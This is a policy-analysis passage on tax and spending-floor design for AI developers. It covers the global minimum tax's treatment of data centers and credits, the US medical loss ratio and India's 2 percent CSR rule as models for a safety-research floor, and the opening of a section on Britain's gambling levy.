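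This order takes away much of the reason to offer a low rate. A country that drops its corporate tax to zero may only hand the revenue to another government, because the company will owe the top-up anyway, so the country might as well collect the money itself. By contrast, a state that drops its sales tax on servers may win a data center from its neighbor. A compute levy could work the same way as the minimum tax, with each participating country charging for compute located in places that had no levy of their own.

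### The exclusion for payroll and equipment

The amount left out in the fourth step will eventually be 5 percent of payroll plus 5 percent of the value of tangible assets, such as buildings and machines. Suppose a company earns €100 million in a country, pays €9 million in tax there, and has a local payroll of €40 million and tangible assets of €400 million. It leaves out €2 million for payroll and €20 million for assets, so the top-up applies to €78 million. Its effective rate of 9 percent is 6 percentage points below the minimum, so it owes a top-up of €4.68 million. Its total tax is €13.68 million, or 13.7 percent of its profit rather than 15.

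The exclusion fell from 10 percent of payroll and 8 percent of assets in 2023 to 9.4 and 7.4 percent in 2026. The same company would owe €3.84 million under the 2023 percentages and €4 million under the 2026 ones. The percentages keep falling every year until 2033, so this part of the tax gets stricter without another vote. In American minimum taxes, most of the reliefs grew over time.

There is a reasonable argument for excluding this income. A company that builds a factory needs some return on it, and taxing only the profit above that return discourages investment less. The exclusion gives no relief to profit from a patent assigned to a subsidiary with no staff, so it suits a tax meant to stop companies from moving profits on paper.

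### What it means for data centers

Data centers benefit more than most businesses because they need a lot of equipment and few people. A data center with €10 billion of buildings and servers, in a country with no corporate tax, might make a profit of €800 million a year. At the long-run rate, it could exclude €500 million from the tax and would owe 15 percent of the remaining €300 million. That comes to €45 million, or 5.6 percent of its profit. At the 2026 rate, it could exclude €740 million and would owe €9 million, or 1.1 percent of its profit. A subsidiary that earned the same €800 million from licensing a model, with no staff or equipment, would owe €120 million.

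A data center that earns less than 5 percent a year on the value of its equipment would owe nothing. The exclusion matters less if AI becomes very profitable. If the same data center made a profit of €3 billion, it would owe €375 million, or 12.5 percent of that profit.

The company doesn't have to match the exclusion to the activity that produced it, because the rules pool all its activities in a country. If the €10 billion data center earned only €200 million, €300 million of the exclusion would be left over. The company could put €300 million of licensing profit in the same country and pay no top-up tax on it. So a developer has a reason to keep legal ownership of its models in the country where it has its servers.

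The exclusion also depends on who owns or leases the equipment. Under the 2021 rules, a tenant can count its right to use a leased building or machine, but an owner cannot count property it holds for lease. A developer that buys computing by the hour from a cloud company usually has a service contract, not a lease, so it would probably get no exclusion for that spending. The cloud company would count the servers instead. Its exclusion would shrink as the servers age and lose value in its accounts, until it replaces them.

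The global minimum tax does little to limit the competition between American states described earlier. It is based on taxes on income, so a country can still exempt servers from sales tax or charge data centers less for electricity without lowering the effective rate calculated in the second step.

### Credits that count as income

A tax credit's value under these rules depends on its legal form. A company adds the credit to its income if the government will pay it in cash when the company owes too little tax to use it, and if the credit meets the OECD's other conditions. An ordinary credit, which can only reduce a tax bill, lowers the tax in the second step. OECD Pillars' *Qualified Refundable Tax Credits* explains that counting the first kind as income generally follows accounting practice, which treats these credits like government grants.

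The difference is large. Suppose the government gives the company in the example a €5 million credit. With an ordinary credit, its tax falls to €4 million and its effective rate to 4 percent, so the top-up is 11 percent of €78 million. With a refundable credit, its tax stays at €9 million and its income rises to €105 million. Its effective rate is then about 8.6 percent, so the top-up is about 6.4 percent of €83 million.

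| | Effective rate before top-up | Top-up | Total tax, less the credit | Kept from the credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | 9 percent | €4.68 million | €13.68 million | |
| Ordinary credit of €5 million | 4 percent | €8.58 million | €12.58 million | €1.10 million |
| Refundable credit of €5 million | 8.6 percent | €5.34 million | €9.34 million | €4.34 million |

The company keeps 22 percent of the ordinary credit and 87 percent of the refundable one. A government that wants to attract research or factories therefore has a strong reason to make its credits refundable. An ordinary credit is even worse for a government with no domestic top-up tax, which gives up €5 million while another country collects €3.9 million of it.

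Countries can thus keep competing, but with credits instead of low rates. This will disappoint anyone who hoped the tax would end the competition, but it would have been hard to prevent, since a government that couldn't use credits could hand out cash grants. Grants at least have to go into the budget, where legislators can see them.

Refundable credits also cost more, because the government has to pay companies that owe no tax. For AI, those payments could be an advantage, since a refundable version of the safety credit that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed would also reach loss-making developers.

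A refundable credit is sometimes the worse choice. OECD Pillars gives an example of a company that can exclude 10 million of income based on its payroll and assets. The company owes no top-up tax with an ordinary credit, because the exclusion covers all of its income. A refundable credit counts as income and pushes the total just above the exclusion, so the company owes 13,020. The owner of a large data center with thin profits could be in that position.

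### Early reliefs and the American objection

In December 2022, before Liechtenstein and other early adopters began applying the tax in 2024, the members agreed on a temporary "safe harbor", a simpler test that lets a company treat its top-up in a country as zero. The test uses the country-by-country reports that large groups already file with tax authorities, which saves a lot of work where taxes are obviously high. Another safe harbor, from July 2023, shielded profits in the parent company's own country from the backstop for years beginning before the end of 2025.

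The second one mattered a great deal to American companies. The server company in the previous section reports a profit of $18 billion and owes $1.68 billion in ordinary tax, because it can deduct its servers immediately. The OECD's rules add the postponed tax, calculated at 15 percent, to the tax it owes, and for equipment they don't reverse this if the postponement lasts longer than five years. That adds $1.5 billion and gives an effective rate of 17.7 percent. But the company also has $1 billion of American research credits, which are ordinary credits and so lower the rate to 12.1 percent. Its tax would be about $520 million short of 15 percent, before the exclusion for payroll and assets.

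Once the shield expired, foreign governments could have collected that money through the backstop. They would have been taxing an American company's profit from the United States because Congress had given the company a tax break for research. Someone who supports a minimum tax could still object to that.

In 2025 the American Treasury secretary asked for American groups to be exempt from collection of the minimum tax by other countries, arguing that they already face minimum taxes at home. Congress was also considering section 899, a provision that would have raised taxes on investors and companies from countries with taxes it defined as unfair. On June 28 the G7 (2025), a group of seven rich democracies, accepted the American idea in principle. The G7 called the removal of section 899 "crucial" to the understanding, so the threat of retaliation was part of the bargain. The 2021 rules had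 already included a commitment to consider how an existing American tax on foreign income would fit alongside them.

Under the G7's four principles, American groups would be fully exempt from both the parent-country charge and the backstop on their profits at home and abroad. Members would address any serious risk to fair competition. The rules would become simpler, and nonrefundable tax credits tied to real activity would be treated more like refundable ones.

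### The side-by-side package

The wider membership, by then 147 countries and jurisdictions, adopted the plan on January 5, 2026. The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026) sets out the terms. The plan is formally guidance on applying the 2021 rules, which already allowed for safe harbors. The exemption for American groups is therefore a safe harbor, the same legal form used for a test meant to reduce paperwork.

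The exemption doesn't mention the United States. It is available to any group whose parent is in a country with a qualifying tax system, which must have:

- a corporate tax rate of at least 20 percent
- a domestic top-up tax, or a 15 percent minimum tax on the profit in companies' accounts, that covers a substantial part of large groups' income
- a broad tax on its companies' foreign income, including profits they have not brought home
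- no material risk that its groups pay less than 15 percent overall, either at home or abroad

RSM, an accounting network, reported that only the United States met the criteria on the day of the announcement. Other countries can ask for an assessment in 2027 or 2028. A second safe harbor protects only the profits a group makes in the country where its parent company is based.

The American minimum tax of 2022 helps to meet the second condition, and the OECD's text allows such a tax to be quite weak. The tax may use tax depreciation, which removes most of the minimum for a company that buys a lot of servers, and it may include an adjustment for stock compensation. In the previous section, the server company owed the minimum only once it took a large deduction for employees' stock, so Congress could apparently weaken the tax further and still meet this condition. The last condition is more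 demanding, but it depends on what counts as a "material risk".

American companies still owe a domestic top-up tax in any host country that has one. If the company in the worked example belonged to an American group, it would still pay its €4.68 million to a host with a domestic top-up tax. If the host had none, other countries could no longer collect it, though the American tax on foreign income might still apply. A French group with the same company in a host without one would owe the full amount to France.

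The exemption weakens the original design's incentive for host countries to collect the top-up. A host country used to gain nothing by leaving it uncollected. Now it can offer American groups, which include many of the largest AI and cloud companies, a lower tax bill by having no domestic top-up. It can't make that offer to them alone and keep an approved top-up for everyone else, because the OECD doesn't approve taxes that treat groups differently based on whether they use the exemption.

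The package also extended the temporary country-by-country safe harbor through tax years ending on June 30, 2029, according to JD Supra's *What a relief*. Groups in every country can use a permanent test, based on a simplified effective tax rate, from 2027, and in some cases from 2026. The exemption for American groups isn't retroactive. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* notes that the original rules and their temporary safe harbors still govern 2024 and 2025.

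### More room for tax incentives

From 2026, a company in any country can choose to count certain ordinary credits as tax paid. Bloomberg Tax's *New OECD Rules Impact Tax Incentive Design for Global Businesses* (2026) calls this a substantial policy shift that is likely to change how governments design incentives.

The amount is normally capped at 5.5 percent of payroll or yearly depreciation in the country, whichever is larger. The company can instead choose a cap of 1 percent of the value of its depreciable assets, but it must then keep that method for five years.

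The cap depends heavily on the type of asset. If the €400 million of assets in the worked example are buildings that last 40 years, yearly depreciation might be €20 million. The company would do best with the 1 percent option, which would let it count €4 million of its €5 million credit. Its effective rate would be 8 percent and its top-up €5.46 million, so it would keep €4.22 million of the credit, almost as much as if the credit were refundable.

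Servers wear out much faster. If the company replaces them every five years, assets worth €400 million on average would lose about €160 million a year, and 5.5 percent of that is €8.8 million. This is more than the €5 million credit, so the company could count the whole credit, its top-up would stay at €4.68 million, and it would keep all €5 million. The new rule therefore suits data centers especially well. With the same ordinary credit, the company owed €12.58 million in total tax under the 2021 rules and now owes €8.68 million. The floor has eroded, because the company pays 8.7 percent even though the minimum rate is still 15 percent.

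Much of that fall would have happened anyway as governments switched to refundable credits, a change that already brought the total down to €9.34 million. The new treatment makes the switch unnecessary and ends an odd preference for one legal form over another. A company with a refundable credit can also choose the new treatment, up to the cap.

To be eligible, an incentive must depend on what the company has already spent or on how much tangible property it has produced, and the benefit can't exceed the spending. The incentive must also be generally available, which rules out private deals between a government and one company. A country could offer a credit for safety research, because it depends on spending. A credit per token wouldn't qualify as a production incentive, because tokens aren't tangible. Special low rates on patent profits don't qualify merely because the profits are large.

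The OECD says these limits will preserve "an effective floor on income tax competition". They stop a government from refunding a large company's whole tax bill while the company employs nobody and owns little. But the cap grows with the company's spending, as Virginia's exemption for servers did, and has no fixed maximum in euros.

### Changes since January 2026

Governments still have to write the package into their own laws. Liechtenstein's government, for example, has issued a report on the legal changes, which mainly concern relief for American groups.

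The package's terms were unchanged in October 2026, according to the OECD's *Global Anti-Base Erosion Model Rules (Pillar Two)*. Members had added mostly technical guidance. In May their guidance covered companies whose accounting year lasts 52 or 53 weeks, and the OECD published a new edition of its commentary.

The guidance of September 11 matters more to whether the floor holds. Under it, "explicitly conditional taxes" don't count as tax paid. Without this rule, a country could tax only groups that would owe a top-up elsewhere, and leave American groups untaxed. On the same day, the OECD published its method for reviewing national laws. Both are meant to close gaps that the exemption opened, and they show that guidance can tighten a floor as well as loosen it.

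The larger test will be a review due by 2029, which the OECD calls a stocktake. Members will check whether profits are moving to low-tax countries that have no domestic top-up tax, and whether companies are moving their headquarters to get the exemption. The members deciding how to respond will include the countries that benefit from the exemption. They have promised to act on any substantial risk, but the text contains no penalty and doesn't end the exemption automatically.

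### How much money the tax raises

The best evidence on how much the reliefs cost is the 2025 study of company tax returns in 16 countries, described at the start. Its figures imply that if companies didn't change their behavior, the global minimum tax would add about 3.5 percent to corporate tax revenue on average, compared with 14 percent for a plain minimum. The study predates the 2026 package, which should lower the 3.5 percent because it gives companies options they will use only when doing so saves them money.

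Actual receipts will take time to interpret. A group has 18 months after the end of its first year under the tax to file the international return, so returns for 2024 were generally due at the end of June 2026. That month, the OECD was still issuing workarounds for the filing software.

As with the American minimum taxes, small receipts wouldn't prove that the tax had failed. If a country raises its ordinary rate from 9 to 15 percent because of the agreement, the company in the worked example pays €6 million more, but none of it counts as top-up tax. An accurate estimate of the agreement's effect would include such increases but leave out tax increases since 2021 that had other causes.

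### The defenders' case

Defenders of the exclusions and exemptions argue that fewer countries would have joined a stricter tax. The countries that joined in 2021 produce more than 95 percent of the world's output, and some of them rely on tax incentives to attract factories. Without an exclusion for real investment, those countries would have had to give up much more. The argument is plausible, though it can't be tested. Membership matters because the backstop works better when more countries can apply it.

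The American exemption has a similar defense. The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2026) says the deal protects the gains made so far and offers stability. The alternative in 2025 may well have been section 899 and a round of retaliation. The United States also made a considerable concession by agreeing that domestic top-up taxes would still apply to American groups, since many of those groups' foreign profits are in countries that could have such a tax.

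The defenders are also right that the floor raised the lowest tax a company could pay. If the host in the worked example charged no tax, the company could have paid nothing on its €100 million before the agreement. Under the 2021 rules it would owe €11.7 million, or €15 million if it had no staff or equipment there. Even a minimum with gaps removes most of the advantage of a zero rate for a company that books its profits where it has few staff and little equipment.

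That defense is much weaker for data centers, which need billions of euros of equipment to earn their profits. The zero-tax data center described above would pay 1.1 percent in 2026, with the rules working as their drafters intended.

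## Minimum spending shares for US health insurers and Indian companies

Under a spending floor, firms spend the money themselves, whereas the minimum taxes described above send it to governments. At least two existing laws set such floors. American health insurers have had to spend a minimum share of their premiums on medical care since 2011, and India has expected larger companies to spend 2 percent of their profits on social causes since 2014. Like Becker's proposal, both laws set a share and let firms choose much of the spending.

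### The medical loss ratio

Congress set the insurers' minimum in the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The share of premiums that an insurer spends on care is called its medical loss ratio, because insurers traditionally describe the claims they pay as losses. The U.S. Code's *Bringing down the cost of health care coverage* requires a ratio of at least 80 percent for policies sold to individuals and small employers, and 85 percent for large employers. States may demand more. An insurer that falls short has to refund the difference to its customers:

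> ratio = (medical claims + quality improvement) ÷ (premiums − taxes and fees)
>
> rebate = (minimum ratio − actual ratio) × (premiums − taxes and fees)

The full calculation also adjusts for payments between insurers that compensate those with sicker customers. "Quality improvement" means work such as preventing hospital readmissions or reducing medical errors. Salaries, advertising and profit must come out of the remaining 15 or 20 percent.

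Suppose an insurer collects $1.05 billion from individual customers and pays $50 million in taxes and fees, which leaves $1 billion. It spends $770 million on claims and $10 million on quality improvement. Its ratio is 78 percent, so it owes its customers 2 percent of $1 billion, or $20 million.

Suppose the insurer then counts $20 million of its rent and computer costs as quality improvement. Its reported spending on quality improvement rises to $30 million, its ratio reaches 80 percent, and customers lose their $20 million rebate. Patients get no additional care. Until the insurer reaches the minimum, each relabeled dollar saves it a dollar, the same as a dollar of credit would under a levy.

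The exclusion of taxes and fees matters even more in this example. If the insurer had to count the whole $1.05 billion, its ratio would be about 74 percent and it would owe $60 million. The exclusion is easy to defend, since an insurer can't spend its tax money on care. But when the minimum is high, even a modest change in the base can greatly change the amount owed.

### Waivers and small insurers

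The secretary of health and human services can change the 80 percent minimum for a state if that minimum might destabilize the state's market for individual policies. For instance, insurers might threaten to leave a state with few competitors. If the secretary lowered the minimum to 75 percent, the insurer in the example would owe nothing. The insurers with the lowest ratios therefore have the most to gain from making such a threat. But the waiver power is narrow, because the secretary has to identify a particular state and a particular harm, and it doesn't extend to the 85 percent minimum for large employers. A separate clause allows adjustments for volatility caused by the new state insurance exchanges.

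Small insurers need a different kind of relief, because their ratios depend heavily on luck. If 1,000 customers pay $5,000 each, one patient who needs $500,000 of treatment raises the ratio by 10 percentage points. Insurers with fewer than 1,000 customers in a market are therefore exempt, and some larger ones have a lower target. UnitedHealthcare's *Medical loss ratio* also mentions adjustments for plans that are mostly new, plans covering Americans abroad and "mini-med" plans, which offer limited benefits. In January 2025 the Federal Register (2025) published a change to the reporting and rebate rules for "qualifying issuers".

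Since 2014 the calculation for US health insurers has used a three-year average. An insurer of constant size with ratios of 70, 90 and 80 percent averages 80 percent, so it meets an 80 percent minimum and owes no refund. Under a yearly test it would have refunded a tenth of its premiums for the first year and received no credit for exceeding the minimum in the second. A safety floor could use the same method, since research spending varies as projects start and stop.

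Averaging makes the rule slower to respond, however. Insurers that sold policies to individuals spent 93 percent of their premiums on claims in 2025, according to *2026 Medical Loss Ratio Rebates*, an analysis for the health research group KFF (McGough, Ortaliza and Cox, 2026). Some may still owe rebates in 2026 because they were very profitable in 2023 and 2024.

The largest group outside the rule is people whose employers "self-fund", meaning the employer pays medical bills itself and hires an insurer only to process them. About two-thirds of people with insurance through work are in such plans. This gap is fairly minor because the insurer doesn't keep what is left of the premium when claims are low.

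### The rebates

Insurers had paid $14.4 billion in rebates by the start of 2026 and expected to pay another $759 million during the year. Yearly rebates reached a record $2.5 billion in 2020 and were still $2.1 billion in 2021, but were $958 million in 2024 and $1.6 billion in 2025. McGough and colleagues trace the record mainly to 2018, when insurers raised premiums steeply after the federal government stopped reimbursing them for discounts they had to give poorer customers. The increases were larger than insurers needed, and the three-year average kept 2018 in the calculation for rebates paid through 2021.

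The rebates are small for customers. The average rebate in 2025 was $233 per person for individual policies and $91 for people covered by large employers, who may have to share it with the employer. Mark Farrah Associates, a data company, calculates that rebates for 2024 came to 0.74 percent of premiums for individual policies and 0.37 percent for small employers. In Alabama they were 2.23 percent of adjusted premiums.

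Rebates are a poor measure of whether the rule works, because an insurer that reaches the minimum pays none. A fall in rebates could mean that insurers are spending more on care, charging less, or getting better at relabeling other expenses as care. Telling these apart requires looking at claims and premiums separately.

### Costs rose and premiums barely moved

*Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2018) studied the federal rule using insurers' financial reports from 2005 to 2013. Twenty-nine states already had minimum ratios before the rule, but the median was only 65 percent and states hardly enforced them against actual results. In 2010, more than half of customers in the individual market had insurers with ratios below 80 percent. The federal rule therefore forced some insurers to change a great deal and others not at all, creating a natural experiment.

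The study sorted insurers by their average ratio from 2006 to 2010, so that one unusual year would not put a company in the wrong group. It then compared how the two groups changed once the rule began. The data end before the much larger insurance reforms of 2014.

Among the 184 insurers in the market for individual policies, those that had been below the minimum raised their ratios by 7.3 percentage points more than the comparison group. Their average shortfall had been about 8 points, so the rule moved them most of the way to the minimum. Nearly all of the change came from higher claims, which rose by about 7 percent on average, with the increase growing from about 5 percent in 2011 to 11 percent in 2013. Premiums were 2.5 percent lower, which the economists could not distinguish from no change. When they accounted for how far each insurer was below the minimum, they did find a drop in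 premiums in 2011, but it then faded.

Claims under employers' policies rose by about 2 percent, but this estimate is imprecise. This part of the study is weaker because the older data combine small and large employers, which have different minimums.

The rule raised claims, although Congress had titled the provision "Bringing down the cost of health care coverage," because it limits an insurer's margin as a share of premiums but not in dollars. An insurer with $800 million of claims can charge $1 billion and keep $200 million for expenses and profit. If its claims rise to $880 million, it can charge $1.1 billion and keep $220 million, provided its customers will pay. The rule also weakens the reason to bargain with hospitals. If an insurer collects $100 in premiums and negotiates its claims down from $80 to $79, it bears the whole cost of negotiating but must give the dollar it saved to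 its customers.

Cicala and colleagues could not determine what the extra money bought. Sicker customers probably don't explain the increase, because even if enrollment had grown by 20 percent, the newcomers would have had to cost 42 percent more than existing customers. Either the policies became more generous, which would have helped customers, or the insurers put less effort into holding down prices, which would have helped mostly hospitals and doctors. Marone told the American Economic Association that some of the increase had "in all likelihood" gone into lower out-of-pocket costs.

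Other parts of the health law took effect at about the same time, including a requirement to let young adults stay on their parents' policies. Young adults are cheap to insure, so this should have lowered the average claim rather than raised it. The draft also treats nonprofit insurers as exempt, although the statute does not exempt them. The mistake could have put some affected insurers in the comparison group, but the estimated change in ratios was almost the same (7.7 points) when the economists left nonprofits out.

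The study also casts doubt on how the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the agency in charge, has measured the rule's success. The agency estimated savings by applying insurers' old ratios to their current claims. Suppose an insurer's premium stays at $100 while the claims it pays rise from $70 to $80. At the old ratio of 70 percent, $80 of claims would have meant a premium of $114, so the agency's method gives a saving of $14 even though the customer still pays $100.

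A safety floor based on a share of research spending would give developers the same two ways to comply. A developer that spends $400 million of a $10 billion budget on safety could meet a 5 percent floor by moving $100 million into safety research, or by cutting its total budget to $8 billion. The insurers' behavior suggests that developers would usually choose the first, and that some of the $100 million might go into paying more for the same work, since a developer under a floor has little reason to look for cheaper ways to do it.

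### How much insurers relabeled

If insurers had met the minimum mainly by relabeling, reported spending on quality improvement should have risen by about as many dollars as administrative spending fell. Among the affected insurers in the individual market, administrative costs fell by about 13 percent and quality spending rose by roughly the same percentage, though the rise was not statistically significant. For an insurer with $1 billion of premiums, quality spending would have risen from about $10 million to $11 million, while administrative costs would have fallen from about $130 million to $113 million. Relabeling could therefore explain only a small part of the fall. These figures are less reliable than the ones for claims, because insurers began reporting the categories only in 2010, which leaves one year of data from before the minimum took effect.

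The economists found that the total adjustments between an insurer's raw claims and its final figure were about 2 percentage points larger for insurers that would otherwise have owed a rebate. That is small compared with a shortfall of 8 points, so relabeling can't explain most of the improvement in ratios. But for the insurer at 78 percent in the earlier example, a 2-point difference would eliminate the whole $20 million.

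Chinese companies relabeled on a much larger scale. Chen, Liu and colleagues attributed about a quarter of the research spending those companies reported to relabeling. The difference is most likely due to the kind of spending each rule counts. Most of an insurer's qualifying money goes to outside hospitals and doctors, who bill for each treatment. Research spending is mostly on salaries and equipment inside the company, where managers decide what to call it. Safety research at an AI developer is much more like this internal spending, so the Chinese estimate is probably the better guide to how much developers would relabel.

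### Narrowing what counts

Quality improvement, the part of the insurers' rule that most resembles research, has caused disputes out of proportion to its size. From the 2017 reporting year, regulators let insurers claim a flat 0.8 percent of premiums for it instead of adding up their actual spending. An insurer with $1.05 billion of premiums could claim $8.4 million even if it had spent only $2 million. The flat amount saved paperwork and was close to average spending, but insurers that spent more could still report their actual costs, so the option could only raise reported ratios. A federal court in Maryland struck it down in March 2021. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) then required insurers to itemize their spending again from the 2020 reporting year.

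Even with itemizing, insurers counted different costs. CMS's *HHS Notice of Benefit and Payment Parameters for 2023 Final Rule* (2022) describes how some insurers counted only direct costs, such as the salaries of staff doing the work, while others added a share of general overhead, marketing, office space, computer systems and contractors' profits. Two insurers with identical programs could therefore report very different amounts, and the one that counted only direct costs was more likely to owe a rebate.

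In May 2022 HHS limited what insurers can count as quality improvement spending to expenses directly related to the activity. If an employee spends part of the week on a quality program, the insurer can't count part of that employee's software license. If the insurer hires a contractor to run the program, it can't count the contractor's profit or overhead. Some insurers objected that this would discourage them from hiring experts. HHS replied that an insurer running the program itself couldn't count its own profit or overhead either.

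A commenter also asked the department to set clear limits on counting "utilization management", the process of deciding whether a treatment is necessary before or while a patient receives it. Insurers often do this to save money. The department made no change, because its rules already excluded those costs. UnitedHealthcare summarizes the rule more broadly, describing activities designed mainly to control costs as administrative.

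The narrower definition formally applied to reports for 2021, although the department promised not to penalize insurers for honest mistakes until the following year's reports. By then the minimum had been in force for a decade. As with the international guidance of September 2026 on conditional taxes, officials closed the gap without a new law. They relied on examiners who had found the overhead in insurers' accounts.

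A safety floor could use the direct-cost test almost unchanged. The developer would count the pay of researchers running a safety experiment and the compute it used, but not a share of headquarters rent or the chief executive's salary. The test would not determine whether the experiment was safety research.

### Bonuses and insurer-owned clinics

Examiners found that some insurers also avoided rebates through bonuses to hospitals or doctors. According to Georgetown CHIR's *Questionable Quality Improvement Expenses Drive Proposed Changes to Medical Loss Ratio Reporting*, these insurers had agreed to pay the bonuses if they missed their minimum ratio, regardless of whether care or patients' health improved. The insurer in the earlier example could pay $20 million to doctors and report it as spending on care, instead of refunding it to customers.

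The insurer pays out the $20 million either way, so it is no richer that year. But doctors who expect such a bonus may accept lower fees or agree to stay in the insurer's network, while a customer who gets a $50 check may still change insurers.

An insurer that owns clinics has a simpler motive to pay more for care, because the money stays within the group. In its 2022 rule, HHS distinguished a clinic's profit and overhead from those of a contractor running a quality program. The clinic's job is to treat patients, so everything the insurer pays it for treatment counts as care, including the clinic's profit. If the insurer at 78 percent paid its own clinics $20 million more for the same treatments, it would reach 80 percent and owe no rebate, and the group would keep the $20 million. Companies shift profit between countries in the same way, through the prices their affiliates charge each other.

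The examiners' findings cover doctors and hospitals in general, so they don't show how often insurers overpay clinics they own. An insurer may have good reasons to own clinics, such as coordinating treatment. A high price doesn't prove that an insurer is avoiding the spending minimum, because the clinic may provide better care or have sicker patients.

AI developers could do something similar by setting up a safety institute and paying it generously. A law could prevent this by counting what the institute spends on research rather than what the developer pays it. If the developer paid the institute $200 million and the institute spent $120 million on research, only $120 million would count.

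### India's 2 percent rule

Section 135 of India's Companies Act 2013 applies a much smaller percentage to a much vaguer purpose, corporate social responsibility (CSR). The rule took effect on April 1, 2014, and Srivastava, in *CSR in India*, describes India as the first country to make such spending a legal requirement. Raithatha, in *CSR mandate In India*, gives three size tests, and a company that meets any one of them in a financial year is covered:

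- net worth of at least 5 billion rupees
- annual turnover of at least 10 billion rupees
- annual profit of at least 50 million rupees

At the 2014 exchange rate of about 60 rupees to the dollar, these thresholds came to roughly $83 million, $167 million and $0.8 million. The profit test is by far the easiest to meet, since even a company with moderate sales can pass it. A company with heavy losses can still be covered because of its turnover.

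A covered company should spend 2 percent of its average profit over the previous three years. If it earned 400 million, 500 million and 600 million rupees, the average is 500 million and the required amount is 10 million. A covered company that broke even over the three years doesn't have to spend anything.

The profit test creates a small notch. A company with steady profits of just under 50 million rupees owes nothing, and at 50 million it should spend about 1 million. Only a company with a profit between 50 million and about 51 million would come out ahead by earning less, and only if it also stayed below the other two thresholds. Avoiding the paperwork may give some companies another reason to report slightly lower profits. Even so, this threshold gives companies much less reason to hold back than a floor based on a large research budget would.

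The act lists the kinds of activity that qualify, such as education, hunger relief and environmental protection. A company must set up a board committee to draw up a policy, but *Beyond disclosure*, a paper from the Indian School of Business, notes that the law leaves firms with "broad discretion on how and where to spend."

At first the rule was "comply or explain." A company that spent less than 2 percent had to publish its reasons but paid no penalty. Parliament later tightened the rule, and since 2021 companies have had to transfer unspent money to a fund named in the law or set it aside for a continuing project. Companies that do neither face fines. The required transfer works as a levy on underspending, much like the shortfall payment suggested earlier for California.

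### When a minimum pulls spending down

India's 2 percent rule changed companies' behavior even while they could spend less by explaining why. Dharmapala and Khanna (2016), in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, collected the CSR disclosures of a group of large firms by hand. Firms that had been spending less than 2 percent increased their CSR activity after the law took effect, while large firms that had been spending more cut back.

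The second result matters most for anyone designing a floor. If one company raises its spending from 1 to 2 percent of profit and an equally profitable one drops from 3 to 2 percent, total spending stays the same. The total could fall if the companies that cut their spending are the larger ones.

Dharmapala and Khanna explore several explanations. The law may have given companies a target. A manager who wanted to spend 4 percent had previously needed only to show that the projects were worthwhile, but now had to justify spending twice what Parliament thought appropriate. Generous spending may also have become less useful as publicity once every large company had to spend something.

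Part of the fall may have been unrelated to the law. A company that builds a hospital one year will probably spend less the next, so any group chosen for its high spending will tend to spend less later. Cicala and colleagues addressed this problem by averaging insurers' ratios over five years. The Indian result is more convincing the more regularly the companies had spent above 2 percent. It also comes from large firms in the comply-or-explain period, so it can't show how companies responded to the later penalties.

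The wider study, *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (2016), compares firms on either side of the size thresholds. These firms should be similar apart from the legal duty. The method is strong as long as companies can't easily choose which side they fall on. If many held their profits just below 50 million rupees, the two groups would differ in more than their legal duty.

American insurers did not retreat in a comparable way. After 2011 the insurers below the minimum moved up, and many ended close to it, but ratios above the minimum hardly changed. In 2025 the average insurer spent 93 percent of premiums on claims for individual policies, 87 percent for small employers and 91 percent for large ones, even before counting spending on quality improvement or subtracting taxes from premiums.

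An insurer that spends 90 percent of premiums on care can't simply decide to spend 80, because it owes its customers the treatment their policies cover, and some of them would leave if it raised premiums instead. An Indian company can cut its school program more easily because it owes the pupils nothing. Safety research is closer to the school program, since customers have no contract entitling them to it and most couldn't tell if it shrank.

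Suppose five AI developers each have a research budget of $10 billion. Four spend 1 percent on safety and the fifth spends 6 percent, for a total of $1 billion. A 2 percent floor makes the first four double their spending, which adds $400 million. If the fifth then drops to 2 percent, its $400 million cut brings the total back to $1 billion. The money would be spread more evenly, which might be worth something if the four had been dangerously careless, but the developer with the strongest safety program would have cut its safety spending by two-thirds.

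Lawmakers could bar a developer from cutting its safety spending below its own past average. That would protect existing programs, but a developer that expected the law would have a reason to keep spending low until it took effect, and one that had spent generously would be held to a higher minimum than its competitors. The public reporting that Becker wants would be milder, but Indian companies already had to disclose their CSR spending, and large ones cut it anyway.

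### Who checks, and who gains from a shortfall

| | American health insurers | Indian companies |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 80 or 85 percent of premiums after taxes and fees | 2 percent of average profit over three years |
| What counts | Claims and direct quality improvement costs | Listed social causes, chosen by the company |
| Who oversees the spending | Federal examiners | A committee of the company's board |
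| Result of a shortfall | Rebates to customers | An explanation at first, then transfers and fines |
| Firms already above the minimum | Little change | Large firms cut back |

The insurers' rule is harder to evade partly because the government publishes each insurer's report and examines the accounts behind it. Insurers must also use uniform definitions, which Congress asked the National Association of Insurance Commissioners to write, subject to the federal health secretary's approval, before the first rebates came due. An AI floor would need a similar body, but its job would be harder because it would lack the decades of debate that insurers and regulators had before 2010 about what counts as a medical claim.

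India's rule relies more on the company's own board. A board committee can stop a manager from spending the money on a private project, but it has no reason to object if the 2 percent goes to a cheap project that helps the company's image. Srivastava credits the law with increasing corporate spending and encouraging organized giving, but warns that it could become a mere financial obligation.

A US health insurer that misses its minimum must rebate the whole shortfall, so underspending brings no profit, and the government doesn't have to prove bad intent. The rebate also has obvious recipients, the insurer's customers. A safety floor for AI developers has no such obvious recipients, because the research would protect many people who never bought anything from the developer. If the shortfall went to a research fund instead, the law would have to stop the developer from getting the money back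 through grants.

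## Britain's gambling levy for research, prevention and treatment

Britain already makes the gambling industry pay for research into the harm it causes. Until April 2025, gambling companies decided how much to give and to whom. Since then, they have owed the regulator a fixed percentage, and public bodies have decided how to spend it. The Gambling Act 2005 allowed for such a levy, but no government used the power for almost twenty years.

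### Contributions without a set amount

The Gambling Commission, which licenses gambling companies, used to require each company to give money every year to organizations working on research, prevention or treatment. It had no legal power to set an amount, so contributions varied widely, according to the UK government's *Consultation on the structure, distribution and governance of the statutory levy*. Even a token payment could meet this requirement. Outsiders couldn't tell which companies gave very little, because the Commission published totals but not each company's contribution.

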